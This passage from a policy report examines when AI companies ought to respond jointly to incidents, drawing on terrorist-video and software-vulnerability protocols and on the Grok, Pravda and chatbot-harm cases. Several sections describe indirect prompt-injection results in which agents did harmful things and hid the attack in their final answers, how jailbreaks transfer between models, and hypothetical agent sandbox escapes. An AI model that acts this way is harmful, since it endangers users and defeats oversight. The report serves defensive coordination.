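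None of these tests was written for companies that want to act together without a government in charge. In 2013 the White House asked its telecommunications advisory committee, NSTAC, to identify triggers and thresholds for cooperation among companies as well as with the government. The committee produced a scale of five colored levels and found that there was no effective way to mobilize companies quickly for a large incident (NSTAC, 2014). It did not decide which specific events should trigger a mobilization, and wanted a new group of companies and security agencies to do that after agreeing on what most needed protection.

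NSTAC also noticed that companies had come to treat once high-profile kinds of attacks as routine. This could easily happen with AI. If a company sees an agent escape every month, "unusual" is no longer a useful criterion, even though the escapes are still just as dangerous.

Five years later an industry group, the Council to Secure the Digital Economy (CSDE), took up the same problem and largely avoided thresholds. CSDE's *Cyber Crisis* (2019) goes through twelve scenarios and lists who would probably have to respond to each. For a processor flaw, the list includes chip and equipment makers, operating-system vendors and cloud hosts; for hijacked internet traffic, it includes network operators and the makers of their equipment. The lists, which came from a survey of the group's members, help a company decide whom to call, which takes valuable time in a real incident, but someone still has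 to decide whether to call at all.

### The protocol for terrorist videos

In March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed part of the attack live on Facebook. Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies of the video in the first 24 hours, and other copies spread across competing platforms. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube had founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) two years earlier. After Christchurch, its members wrote a rule for acting together if a similar attack occurred.

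They called it the Content Incident Protocol. According to GIFCT's *Content Incident Protocol*, all four of these conditions had to hold:

1. A terrorist, violent extremist or mass violence attack has taken place in the real world.
2. The attacker or an accomplice has streamed or recorded video of it.
3. The video shows murder or attempted murder.
4. The video is on members' platforms, or is "so broadly online that such distribution appears inevitable".

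These are good conditions because people can check them within hours by watching the video and seeing where it has spread, without scoring the attack's severity or working out the attacker's motives. The conditions also match what the companies can do. After activation, members add hashes of the video to a shared database. A hash is a digital fingerprint that lets a platform recognize a copy of the video when someone uploads it. Without a video, there is nothing to hash, and members could do little together beyond talking on a group call.

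The fourth condition lets the companies act before the video reaches them, as long as it is almost certain to arrive. This condition is much narrower than the immediate triggers for stolen model weights, but much easier to apply.

GIFCT's Operating Board, which consists of member companies, formally decided to activate the protocol. GIFCT then told all its members and the relevant governments, and kept members updated while the protocol was active. It ended the response once members confirmed that the amount of content and its potential impact had "noticeably decreased", and held a debriefing afterwards.

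In September 2019, companies, police forces and governments tested the protocol on a six-part scenario at Europol's headquarters in The Hague. GIFCT activated the protocol for the first time a month later, after a gunman attacked a synagogue in Halle, Germany. A second exercise took place in New Zealand that December.

The 2022 shooting at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, shows the value and limits of GIFCT's protocol. The gunman opened fire at about 2:30 p.m. and streamed the attack on Twitch. Twitch cut the stream within two minutes, and GIFCT activated the protocol at 4:52 p.m., which is quick for a decision that involves several companies. Even so, a copy on the video site Streamable got more than three million views before the site removed it. A hash database only helps on platforms that check uploads against it, and even there edited copies can get through.

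The other notable case, and the most important the forum had faced, is Hamas's attack on Israel on October 7, 2023. Attackers filmed killings and the footage spread widely online, so all four conditions appear to have been met. Yet the conditions did not settle how the forum responded. GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity*, a public log of every activation, lists the attack only as an "Incident", a lower level than the protocol. One possible explanation is that the protocol suited a single attacker with a single video, and worked less well for a war that produced new footage every day.

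### How often the terrorism forum activated

GIFCT had added the "Incident" and one other level below the protocol so that it could respond to a wider range of events. In September 2025, it replaced all three levels with three new types of activation. GIFCT (2025) said the change followed an independent review and consultation with members and outside groups. GIFCT's *The Incident Response Framework* calls the new types "non-hierarchical", meaning they differ in the kind of event they cover, not its severity.

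The log contains 56 activations up to October 2, 2026:

| Type | Use | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| Content Incident Protocol | Attacker's video of a killing or attempted killing | 10, including Christchurch as a prototype |
| Content Incident | Lower level, 2022 to 2024 | 2 |
| Incident | Lower level, 2021 to 2025 | 15 |
| Perpetrator Content Incident | Attacker has produced content about the attack | 8 |
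| Digital Footprint Incident | Attacker was very active online but made no media of the attack | 7 |
| Incident Advisory | Facts are very unclear, or the event has no obvious end | 14 |

GIFCT activated the three old types 27 times in almost six and a half years, or about four times a year, and the three new types 29 times in less than 13 months. There may have been more attacks, but at least part of the increase probably comes from the wider definitions. Two of the new types do not require any content from the attacker. The third does, but the content no longer has to be a video or show a killing. GIFCT has used this third type eight times in about a year, compared with nine uses of the original protocol between October 2019 and May 2025.

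This need not be a problem, because half of the new activations are advisories, which mostly involve sharing information and which GIFCT can turn into another type of response once the facts are clearer. Advisories are close to the intermediate level that WHO's committee wanted in January 2020. However, the log does not record what members did after each activation, so it cannot show whether members have begun to take activations less seriously.

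The February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, appears both in the log and among the ten incidents on which Gomez and colleagues tested their framework. GIFCT issued an advisory after the shooting, while the framework excluded it because AI had not caused it. Both results are defensible, because GIFCT needs to know only that an attack has taken place and may have an online side. Anyone applying an AI rule has to establish what the AI did, which takes longer and leaves more room for error.

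The public log is worth copying. It lists only the place, date and type of each activation, so it reveals nothing confidential, but outsiders can see from it that the forum's activations have become more frequent. The record does have inconsistencies. GIFCT's page on the old protocol gives a total of six activations but lists nine, and the two pages give different dates for an attack in Eskişehir, Turkey.

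### The software makers' joint plan

The second company-run scheme dealt with security flaws that affected several vendors' products. Cisco, IBM, Intel, Juniper Networks and Microsoft founded the Industry Consortium for Advancement of Security on the Internet (ICASI) in June 2008. According to Cisco's *IT Vendors Create Forum to Drive Global Security* (2008), vendors had no trusted setting for assessing and fixing such flaws together until then.

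The founders said that the consortium's joint plan, the Unified Security Incident Response Plan, would cover global threats affecting the products of several vendors. They did not announce a numerical trigger for joint action, but said that the consortium did not intend to respond to "every product security issue that emerges". Even a severe flaw in one company's router would be left to that company, while a flaw in a protocol that all of the vendors' routers used would qualify if the threat was global. This resembles the previous section's condition for AI companies, that severity should count only when the incident also requires action from others.

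A loose test like this can work in a small group. The five founders were large companies with experienced security teams, and they could settle a doubtful case with a phone call. The test would be harder to use among companies that trust each other less, because a company that did not want to take part could argue that a threat was not global.

The consortium helped respond to two sets of Wi-Fi flaws. In 2017 researchers found a weakness, known as KRACK, in the standard that protects most Wi-Fi networks. Intel said in a statement included in EC-Council's *KRACK Attacks* (2017) that it had learned of the flaw from ICASI and from CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates the handling of software flaws. Intel and the other founding members had set up ICASI for this kind of sharing.

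In the later, larger case, the security researcher Mathy Vanhoef discovered flaws in the Wi-Fi standard and in many products that use it. Some of the flaws dated back to 1997, and every Wi-Fi product Vanhoef tested seemed to have at least one. According to Vanhoef's *FragAttacks* (2021), ICASI and the Wi-Fi Alliance, an industry association, supervised a nine-month effort in which vendors prepared updates before anyone published the details.

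The vendors also agreed to use the same identification number for the same kind of flaw in different companies' products. Normally each company's version would get its own number. The change let a customer ask any vendor whether its product had a particular flaw and get a clear answer. No vendor could have made this decision alone, and AI companies will need something similar to recognize the same failure in one another's models.

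Nine months was acceptable because the public did not know about the flaws and the design flaws were hard to exploit. It would be far too slow a response to an agent that was already breaking into other companies. The case is good evidence that competitors can prepare repairs together in secret, but little evidence of how quickly they could contain an active incident.

Vanhoef published the flaws on May 11, 2021. Seventeen days later, the ICASI consortium became part of the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association. Help Net Security's *ICASI integrates into FIRST PSIRT SIG to enhance the incident response industry* (2021) reported that ICASI would dissolve as an independent organization and transfer all its assets to FIRST. The stated aim was to bring in more companies from around the world.

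FIRST's executive director, Chris Gibson, said in CISO MAG's *We want to bring together incident response and security teams* that FIRST had not been able to provide what the consortium's founders needed in 2007. By 2021 it could, and its group for product security teams, which took over the consortium's work, had members from about 75 companies. Gibson called the behind-the-scenes work of running the joint plan "significant" and said the group would develop the plan further and set up similar groups for other industries.

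The plan then became much less visible. FIRST's *PSIRT SIG*, the group's page from April 2022, lists many goals, nearly all about training, guidance and presentations, and does not mention the joint plan. A smaller working group may have continued it in private, as Gibson had suggested, which would suit confidential work. But running joint responses is a different job from educating an industry, and a group of 75 companies can't rely on the personal trust that five founders had. The Frontier Model Forum, which has six members and a broad program of research and guidance, might face the same problem if it took on joint responses as one more activity.

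### What AI companies can borrow

The parts of these rules that depend on observable facts should transfer well to AI. Companies could copy GIFCT's approach of choosing conditions that an engineer can check in a few hours and that match an action the companies can take together. For a shared sandbox, for example, the conditions might be that a model has escaped, that it used a flaw in the sandbox itself, and that at least one other provider uses the same version. If an engineer confirms all three, the companies would stop their tests and wait for the patch.

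AI companies could afford about as many alerts as GIFCT issues, but they would need a stricter rule for any response that requires a pause in testing. A platform that gets a new hash can block a video at almost no cost and without interrupting its business. Pausing tests is far more expensive. At the previous section's invented figure of $5 million per joint response, GIFCT's last 29 activations would have cost $145 million.

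The largest difference is that the other fields have agreed on what to count. A laboratory can confirm a case of smallpox, and a bank knows how many clients it has. Gomez and colleagues point to the Basel II rules for banks, under which firms sort their losses into standard categories. A regulator can tell what level of losses is normal only once all firms report in the same categories. Banks can then watch for fraud losses that rise above an agreed tolerance, instead of treating every fraud as an emergency.

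This approach would suit the psychological harm that some chatbot users suffer, which continues across many users with no clear start. Some users are always affected, so a rule triggered by any occurrence would always be active. Gomez and colleagues instead propose acting on an abnormal change in the harm's rate, severity or distribution. But providers do not yet measure the same thing, so if OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures both rose, nobody could tell whether the two companies had the same problem. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Anthropic has measured how often conversations with Claude have the potential to disempower the user, and found severe potential in fewer than one in 1,000.

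AI companies also have little data on how often a given kind of event turns out to be industry-wide, the number the earlier formula depends on most. This is a stronger reason to be cautious about precise thresholds like DORA's than to have no rule at all. GIFCT's members wrote their first protocol after a single attack, with no earlier activations to learn from. They kept it narrow, tested it in an exercise within six months, and changed it as they saw what it missed. ICASI's founders relied on a sentence or two about scope.

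Both groups exchanged information that is easier to share than the details of an AI failure. A hash identifies a video without revealing anything about the platform that found it, but no comparable fingerprint exists for a model's tendency to get around its limits. To explain such a failure, a provider may have to show competitors how its tests work, what its model can do and how an attacker could reproduce the failure. The consortium's members faced a milder version of this problem when they shared unpublished flaws. Their methods should also work for flaws in a sandbox or another common component, which are similar, but a failure that arises from a model's training would be much harder to share safely.

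## Incidents that involve several providers

When several providers have similar incidents within a few weeks, there are four main explanations: the same fault has affected all of them, one attacker is using all of their models, the incidents are unrelated, or every product has had the problem for months and people have only now noticed. A joint response is very useful in the first two cases and mostly a waste of effort in the other two.

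### Four explanations for similar incidents

Suppose agents at three providers start deleting customers' files in the same week. All three providers use the same open-source tool to give agents access to files, and its latest update removed a confirmation step. A joint response is very useful here because the providers can compare logs and identify the tool much faster than one could alone, the tool's maker has to write only one fix, and other companies can hold off on the update. The common element could also be a dataset, a cloud service or a testing vendor.

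An attacker who uses several providers' models is harder to spot, because each company sees only part of the activity. Suppose each of three providers investigates any customer who sends more than 50,000 suspicious requests a week. An attacker who sends 120,000 a week can split them evenly and stay under the limit at every provider. If one provider notices anyway and closes the attacker's accounts, the attacker can move the work to the other two. If the providers act together, they can compare payment details, network addresses and prompts, then close all the accounts at the same time.

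OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began cooperating against a common actor of this kind in the spring of 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), they were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect "adversarial distillation". Distillation means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, and the companies' terms of service forbid customers from using their models this way. Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026) adds that the companies saw the resulting imitations as a possible threat to national security.

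This is good evidence that rivals will use the Forum's channel to share signs of a common actor, but weaker evidence that they would run a joint response. Bloomberg Law, citing people familiar with the matter, describes sharing information for detection. It mentions no agreement to close accounts together and no event that prompted the work. Each company was also protecting its own business, whereas the four providers in the earlier sandbox example had much less reason to act, since most of the losses would have fallen on customers and the public.

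Unrelated incidents can look as alarming from outside as incidents with a common cause. One agent may delete files because an engineer gave it the wrong permissions, a second because the model misread an instruction to "clean up", and a third because of an error in the customer's own script. Each company needs a different fix, and none has information that the others need urgently. A joint response would take up three teams' time and establish only that the causes were different.

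A standing condition, such as emotional dependence on chatbots, is a continuing harm spread over many users, with no clear start or single event. A joint response would never end, so the companies would gain more from a shared way of measuring the harm.

### How to match incidents

Finding out which explanation is right requires comparing root causes. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026), the full account of the eight-step framework for governments, sorts root causes into three types. The last column of the table below lists the evidence needed in practice to show that root causes match.

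| Type of root cause | What the incidents have in common | What each provider would have to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | A model, dataset, software component or supplier | Names and versions of the components involved, and when the provider began using them |
| Contextual | A way of deploying AI, a group of users, or an attacker | The kind of product and its users; for an attacker, account details and network addresses |
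| Capability | A behavior that arises independently in different models | Transcripts of the behavior, and prompts that reproduce it |

Capability matches are the most awkward cases. If three providers' models all flatter users into bad decisions, similar training methods may be to blame, but there is no single component to patch. Each company has to retrain its own model and can do so on its own schedule, so the companies usually need to share tests and successful fixes rather than respond jointly. A joint response would be warranted if the behavior were so dangerous that every company should stop using a training method until one of them understands it.

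The framework's shortest time window, 30 days, is for technical causes, because Gomez and colleagues expect a shared component to fail everywhere at about the same time. But companies often discover failures long after they happen, as they did with SolarWinds. A 30-day window could easily miss the link between such failures, and DORA's six months would be safer, although a longer window also matches more incidents by coincidence.

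According to Gomez and colleagues, contextual and capability matches need a central body with data from every provider. A provider can usually make a technical match alone, but even that depends on competitors to some extent. The provider can identify the component that failed in its own system, but competitors have to confirm that they use it too.

Getting that evidence will be hard. In nearly all of their ten test cases, Gomez and colleagues found gaps in the available data, most often in what AI developers hold: interaction logs, the origins of training data, internal safety assessments and records of internal escalation. They doubt that developers would give these to an incident registry unless the law required it. They suggest that developers start by sharing summaries through a body such as the Frontier Model Forum, including the categories of incident they have seen and whether each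 is becoming more frequent.

Summaries would show that file deletions had risen at three companies, but not that all three used the same tool. The companies could therefore share information in two stages. They would share routine counts first, and component names, transcripts or account details only after the counts had triggered an alert. This would keep most confidential material within each company.

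### How often chance produces a cluster

Suppose six providers each have an average of 0.5 file-deletion incidents a quarter, or one every six months, and nothing connects them. A quarter has 13 weeks, so each provider expects 0.5 × 4/13, or about 0.154, incidents in any four weeks. If incidents occur at random at a steady rate, the chance that a given provider has at least one in that time is

1 − e^(−0.154) ≈ 14.3%

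The chance that exactly k of the six providers have an incident in the same four weeks is C(6,k) × 0.143^k × 0.857^(6−k), where C(6,k) is the number of ways to choose k providers out of six. Adding the results for k = 3, 4, 5 and 6 gives about a 4% chance that at least three are affected. Three affected providers would therefore be fairly surprising if the incidents were unrelated.

The result depends heavily on how common the incidents are:

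| Incidents per provider per quarter | At least two of six affected in the same four weeks | At least three of six affected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.05% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 4% |
| 1 | 50% | 19% |
| 2 | 85% | 58% |

A rule that activates whenever two providers have the same problem would be reasonable for very rare events but useless for common ones. Its usefulness also depends on the length of the time window. At 0.5 incidents a quarter, the chance that at least three providers are affected rises from 4% over four weeks to 86% over six months.

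Companies would also run this test all year on many kinds of incident. A year has thirteen four-week periods, and the chance that at least one contains a cluster of three is about 42%. If the companies tracked 20 kinds of incident, each equally common, they could expect nearly one chance cluster every four weeks. A match therefore has to be specific. "The agent deleted files after version 3.2 of the same tool came out" is much better evidence than "the agent deleted files", and makes a long window safe to use.

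Most clusters can be coincidences even if coincidence produces one in only 4% of four-week periods. Suppose a fault that can hit several providers at once occurs in 1% of periods and affects at least three of them 80% of the time. Over 1,000 periods, the companies would see about 8 clusters from common faults and 41 from coincidence. Only about one cluster in six would have a common cause, far below the 96% that a reader might infer from the 4%. On the invented costs used earlier, those odds would still justify a joint response, but spending a few hours comparing component names first would identify many of the coincidences.

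### Why one disclosure leads to others

More seriously, the calculation wrongly assumes that each company's discoveries are independent. When one provider announces an embarrassing incident, the others search their own records for something similar.

Suppose one of the six providers announces a file deletion in September, and the other five each search a year of logs that nobody had examined before. If each provider averages 0.5 incidents a quarter, each of the five has an 86% chance of finding at least one. The chance that two or more of them do is over 99%, and at least three companies would then report the same kind of incident in the same month. Anyone applying the test would put the chance of this at 4%, even though the first announcement had made it almost certain.

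The companies can correct for some of this by dating incidents by when they happened, not when they were found. Coincidence is a good explanation if the newly discovered deletions are scattered over the year, but not if three of them happened in the two weeks after the same update. All six companies should also search the same period with the same method, because a company that keeps logs for only a month will find only recent incidents and make the recent past look worse than it was. So each provider has to disclose when the incident happened, when it noticed, and what prompted it to look.

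A wave of late discoveries can be important even if the incidents had unrelated causes. If five companies all missed the same kind of incident for months, their monitoring probably has the same gap. They can learn from this through ordinary information sharing, since there is no ongoing incident to contain together.

### Grok's sexualized images

The Grok incident caused harm on a large scale but involved only one provider. On December 29, 2025, Elon Musk's platform X began letting users alter photos of real people, including by removing their clothes, according to The Independent. Over nine days, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, of which The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that 1.8 million were sexualized images of women.

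The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok generated over 11 days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the center counted 12,995 of the sample as sexualized, or 65%, which implies about 3 million in total. The center's figure is higher partly because it includes men and children. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives the center's estimate for children alone as 23,000.

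All of these images came from one company's model, and that company could stop them. It restricted the feature on X to paying users on January 9 and limited the editing itself on January 14. Engadget reported that the standalone Grok app still undressed people in images after that, but the company controlled that app too. OpenAI and Google could not have helped contain the harm at its source, so the criterion is not met.

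A rule that counted incidents instead of providers would wrongly call for a joint response to the Grok case. Gomez and colleagues group related incidents to add up their harm, which is the right way to judge how serious the case was, but a million harmful images from one model are still one provider's problem. The sixteen days between the feature's launch and the January 14 restrictions are a good argument for giving someone the power to force a slow company to act, but its competitors don't have that power.

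An alert to other companies would have been worth sending if people had moved to their image generators once Grok refused them. Those companies would then have faced the same users and photos, and much the same prompts.

### The Pravda network's false claims

The Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites, comes much closer to meeting the criterion. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, report that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. They concluded that it was writing for chatbots rather than human readers.

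NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the Pravda network. Its researchers put each claim as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it, according to the German broadcaster DW. The chatbots repeated the claims about 34% of the time and gave no answer another 18% of the time, according to Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives Surreptitiously*.

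NewsGuard did not publish results for each chatbot because it considered the problem systemic. But an average of 34% could mean that all ten chatbots failed about a third of the time, or that three failed nearly always and the other seven hardly ever. In the second case, most of the companies would have little to fix. For a later audit, *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), NewsGuard did offer people who work at AI companies a version that named the chatbots. Anyone trying to match incidents across providers would need that version.

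Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much smaller problem. They ran 13 prompts on four chatbots, four times each in two countries, for a total of 416 answers. Only 5% supported the false claims, and 8% referred to Pravda sites, usually with some sort of caution. They also criticized NewsGuard for not releasing its full set of prompts, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers against the chatbots even when they had flagged a claim as disinformation.

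Nearly all the references to Pravda sites came in reply to very specific questions on subjects that reputable outlets had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues therefore blame "data voids", or gaps in reliable information, rather than successful manipulation. This is a useful correction, but the two explanations are compatible. A propagandist who wanted to influence chatbots would have good reason to write about subjects that nobody else covers. The researchers accept that people may create some voids on purpose.

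More recent results depend just as much on the questions. The think tank Demos analyzed 3,000 answers from five models and found that about one in six supported or amplified the claims of a Russian propaganda outlet, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of their answers when researchers asked only about contested subjects in data voids. Because results range from 5% to 70%, companies would have to agree on a fixed set of questions before they could set a threshold.

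The right response depends on how the claims get into the chatbots' answers. If a chatbot finds a Pravda article through web search, its provider can block the site. If the model was trained on the article, the only complete remedy is to retrain the model, according to DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026). DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, searched for the network's pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training data. The archive held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

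The presence of Pravda articles in Common Crawl does not prove that any model learned from them. Common Crawl adds about 2 billion pages a month, and developers filter what they take. The model that DFRLab tested, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, was too old to have been trained on most Pravda articles, so DFRLab tested it on older propaganda. The model completed an article by the Russian broadcaster RT almost word for word, but could not reproduce anything from another Russian site with nearly 10,000 pages in the archive.

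The Pravda case is therefore a strong match, with a common actor and a common route into several products. But a full joint response would add little, because each provider can block the sites and filter its training data without waiting for the others, and they don't need to act at the same time. A shared list of the network's sites would save the companies effort, especially since the network can always create new ones, but ordinary information sharing is enough for that. A joint response would become worthwhile if the network found a way to make several chatbots give dangerous false instructions during an emergency, when hours would matter.

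The case also shows that a rule has to cover signals from outside the industry. Journalists, intelligence agencies and independent auditors uncovered the campaign, and Gomez and colleagues conclude that developers would not have detected it even if they had shared information perfectly.

### Psychological harm and agreed tolerances

Psychological harm to chatbot users is an ongoing problem that involves several providers. The Future Society (2026), a policy non-profit, links companion chatbots to teenage suicides and to what people have called "AI psychosis". Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, and some of them would have had a crisis anyway. Gomez and colleagues think it is practically impossible to tell whether a particular user would have been harmed without the AI. They suggest testing whether a certain pattern of interaction leads to harm more often than normal.

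Companies could set a limit on how far a harm may rise above its usual level before somebody has to respond, as banks do for fraud losses. In the process Gomez and colleagues describe, providers first agree on categories of harm, then measure them continuously, and only then set the limits. A limit might cover a sudden spike, a sustained increase, or a fixed level of harm in one group of users.

Suppose a provider normally finds signs of psychosis or mania in 70 of every 100,000 weekly users and has set a limit of 85. If the figure rises to 95 after an update, the provider can investigate and perhaps withdraw the update. But if three providers exceed their limits in the same month and only one has changed its product, they should look for a common cause that they could address jointly, such as a prompt on social media that gets chatbots to play along with delusions.

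A limit on sudden spikes would miss slow changes, such as an increase of 2% a month, which is easy to overlook but adds up to 27% in a year. This is a realistic concern because Anthropic's study of 1.5 million Claude conversations found that moderate and severe potential for disempowerment, such as a distorted view of reality, had become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. A tolerance can also make the usual level seem acceptable, even though OpenAI has to work on reducing the number of ChatGPT users who show signs of psychosis or mania whether or not it is rising.

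Providers cannot yet run such a system together, because OpenAI's estimate is a share of weekly users and Anthropic's is a share of conversations. If one conversation in 1,000 were severe, and severe conversations were spread evenly among users who each had 20 conversations a week, about 2% of users would have a severe one in any week. That is nearly 30 times OpenAI's 0.07%, but it does not mean that Claude is more dangerous, because the two companies are counting different problems and the share would be far lower if a few heavy users accounted for most of the severe conversations. Even Gomez and colleagues, who want standard categories, have trouble with the existing ones. They describe the 0.07% in one passage as covering psychosis, mania and suicidal thoughts, and in another they give nearly the same number of users for psychosis and mania alone.

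The published figures are also one-off research results, and a company's figure may change when it improves its detection software, even if its users have not changed. Until providers have common categories, each could keep its own definition and software fixed and tell the others when its rate changes by more than, say, 20%. Two such changes in the same month would be enough for an alert, though they would not prove that the companies had the same problem.

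## Vulnerabilities shared across the industry

A shared vulnerability gives companies a chance to act before anyone gets hurt. But AI models have so many weaknesses in common that a rule calling for a joint response to any shared weakness would always be in effect. Companies also need to know how widely a weakness is likely to be shared and whether it is serious enough to justify interrupting work.

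### Why models have the same weaknesses

Providers train their models on much of the same public text, with similar methods, and the models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong options would agree a third of the time. In a second set of 349 models, pairs agreed 42% of the time, against 13% by chance.

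Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when from different companies. The industry's best models may therefore be less varied than its weaker ones.

Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Two students who had never met would also agree more than a third of the time. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are counted as making the same mistake.

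A second result, from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), needs even more caution. The paper covers 568 forecasting questions put to GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the models' errors. It suggests overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning and similar architecture as causes. But it defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models, so this alone can make their errors correlate. For example, two forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had nothing else in common.

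Switching between vendors helps somewhat. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which a majority vote among three agent-written versions of a program cut average failures from about 387 to 131. In another study it cites, combining models gave less than half the improvement that independent errors would have produced. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that counting providers may overstate how varied a group of models is.

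Models derived from the same weights are the extreme case. Kim and colleagues found that when two of Meta's Llama models, one based on the other, were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. For a model from Google and one from the company Writer, the figure was 99.9%, although the researchers knew of no public statement that the two were related. Outsiders can't always tell which models have a common ancestor, so a provider that learns of a flaw in a base model may be the only one who knows that its own product inherited it.

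Weaknesses also spread through ordinary software. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* reports that several AI inference servers, the programs that run a trained model and return its answers, read incoming messages in the same unsafe way. Developers had copied code from one project to another, sometimes line for line. The affected projects included software from Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, and the open-source projects vLLM and SGLang. Companies that use the same supplier can also share a weakness without copying any code, as with the shared sandbox in the earlier example.

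### How far attacks carry over

Attacks can transfer, meaning that an attack designed for one model also works on another. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that tiny changes to a picture could fool an image classifier, and that the same changes often fooled a classifier trained on different pictures. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues developed attacks on open models that often worked on OpenAI's and Google's commercial chatbots but rarely on Anthropic's.

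*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence, from a public competition. An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material an agent reads, such as an email or a web page. To succeed, a participant had to make the agent do something harmful and give a final answer that didn't reveal the attack. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

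The team then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that participants had found to work on Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model, transferred best, succeeding 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest, succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on other vulnerable models, but 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus 4.5. One template, with small changes, worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

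This lets companies estimate early, and with little effort, how far a weakness extends. If someone breaks the most robust model on the market, the other providers should assume the attack may work on theirs and test it the same day. At the lowest transfer rate of 44%, such an attack would work on about two of five other models on average. If someone breaks a weak model, the makers of other weak models have more reason to worry than the makers of strong ones.

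The exact rates are less reliable. Forty-four attacks is a small sample, and participants could try a method that had worked on one model against another, which may have inflated the transfer rates. They could also see the whole conversation before writing the attack, which a real attacker usually can't. All the models are now at least a generation old.

Similarity between models partly explains why jailbreaks transfer between them. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, compared 20 open-weight models and found that the more alike two models' internal representations were, the better an attack's strength on one predicted its success on the other.

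### A test for shared weaknesses

Whether a shared weakness triggers a joint response should depend on how many providers have it, how easily an attacker could use it, how bad the result would be, whether there is a fix, and whether the weakness is already public.

The count should be the number of organizations that would have to make their own fix, not the number of affected products or customers. Fifty companies that each run their own copy of an open-weight model would count as fifty.

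How easily an attacker could use the flaw matters as much as the damage. In an invented example, an attack would cost $100 million, and four providers could reduce the chance of one from 20% to 5% by fixing the flaw together instead of separately. Acting together would avert $15 million in damage on average, three times the $5 million cost of a joint response in the earlier example. If the attacker needed an employee's password, and the chance fell only from 2% to 0.5%, acting together would avert $1.5 million on average, less than the response would cost.

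The companies' joint response depends mostly on whether a fix exists and whether the flaw is public. If a fix exists and the flaw is public, an alert is usually enough, and each company can install the fix as soon as possible. If a fix exists but the flaw is secret, the companies need to agree on when to release the fix. A secret flaw with no fix calls for joint research. A public flaw with no fix is the most urgent case, since the companies may have to switch off a feature while they look for a fix.

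The copied server code passes this test, at least based on what a researcher would have known just after tracing the copies. The two jailbreaks described in CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) fail it, although they affected more well-known products.

| Question | Copied server code | Two jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Providers affected | At least five projects, each needing its own fix | Eight services for one, seven for the other |
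| Ease of use | Easy for anyone who can send messages to the server | Easy, with almost the same wording everywhere |
| Severity | An attacker can run programs on the server | Low on their own, according to CERT/CC |
| Fix | Known, but each project has to write it | Each provider can adjust its own service |
| Public | Not yet, but the first patch would reveal it | Not at first |
| Result | Joint response | Routine notice |

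A patch to one project's server code endangers the other projects. Once Meta publishes its fix, anyone can read it and search the other projects for the same lines. If the projects release their fixes on the same day, attackers lose that advantage.

The fixes came at different times. Meta's flaw has an identification number from 2024, and the later ones have numbers from 2025. DigiconAsia reported that Nvidia had patched its version while an older vLLM engine was still vulnerable. Each product also got its own number, a problem vendors had avoided with the Wi-Fi flaws of 2021. The severity was uncertain too. *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (The Hacker News, 2025) gives Meta's flaw two scores, 6.3 and 9.3 out of 10, so whether a rule for flaws scored above 7 applied would have depended on whose score the companies used.

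A vulnerability does not call for a joint response just because it affects many providers. The jailbreaks got past the safeguards of services from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and others, but one company's delay in responding did not put the others at much greater risk, and none of them needed another's help. If the same jailbreaks had reliably produced expert help with a biological weapon, one of the immediate triggers would have applied.

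### Disclosing a flaw to many companies

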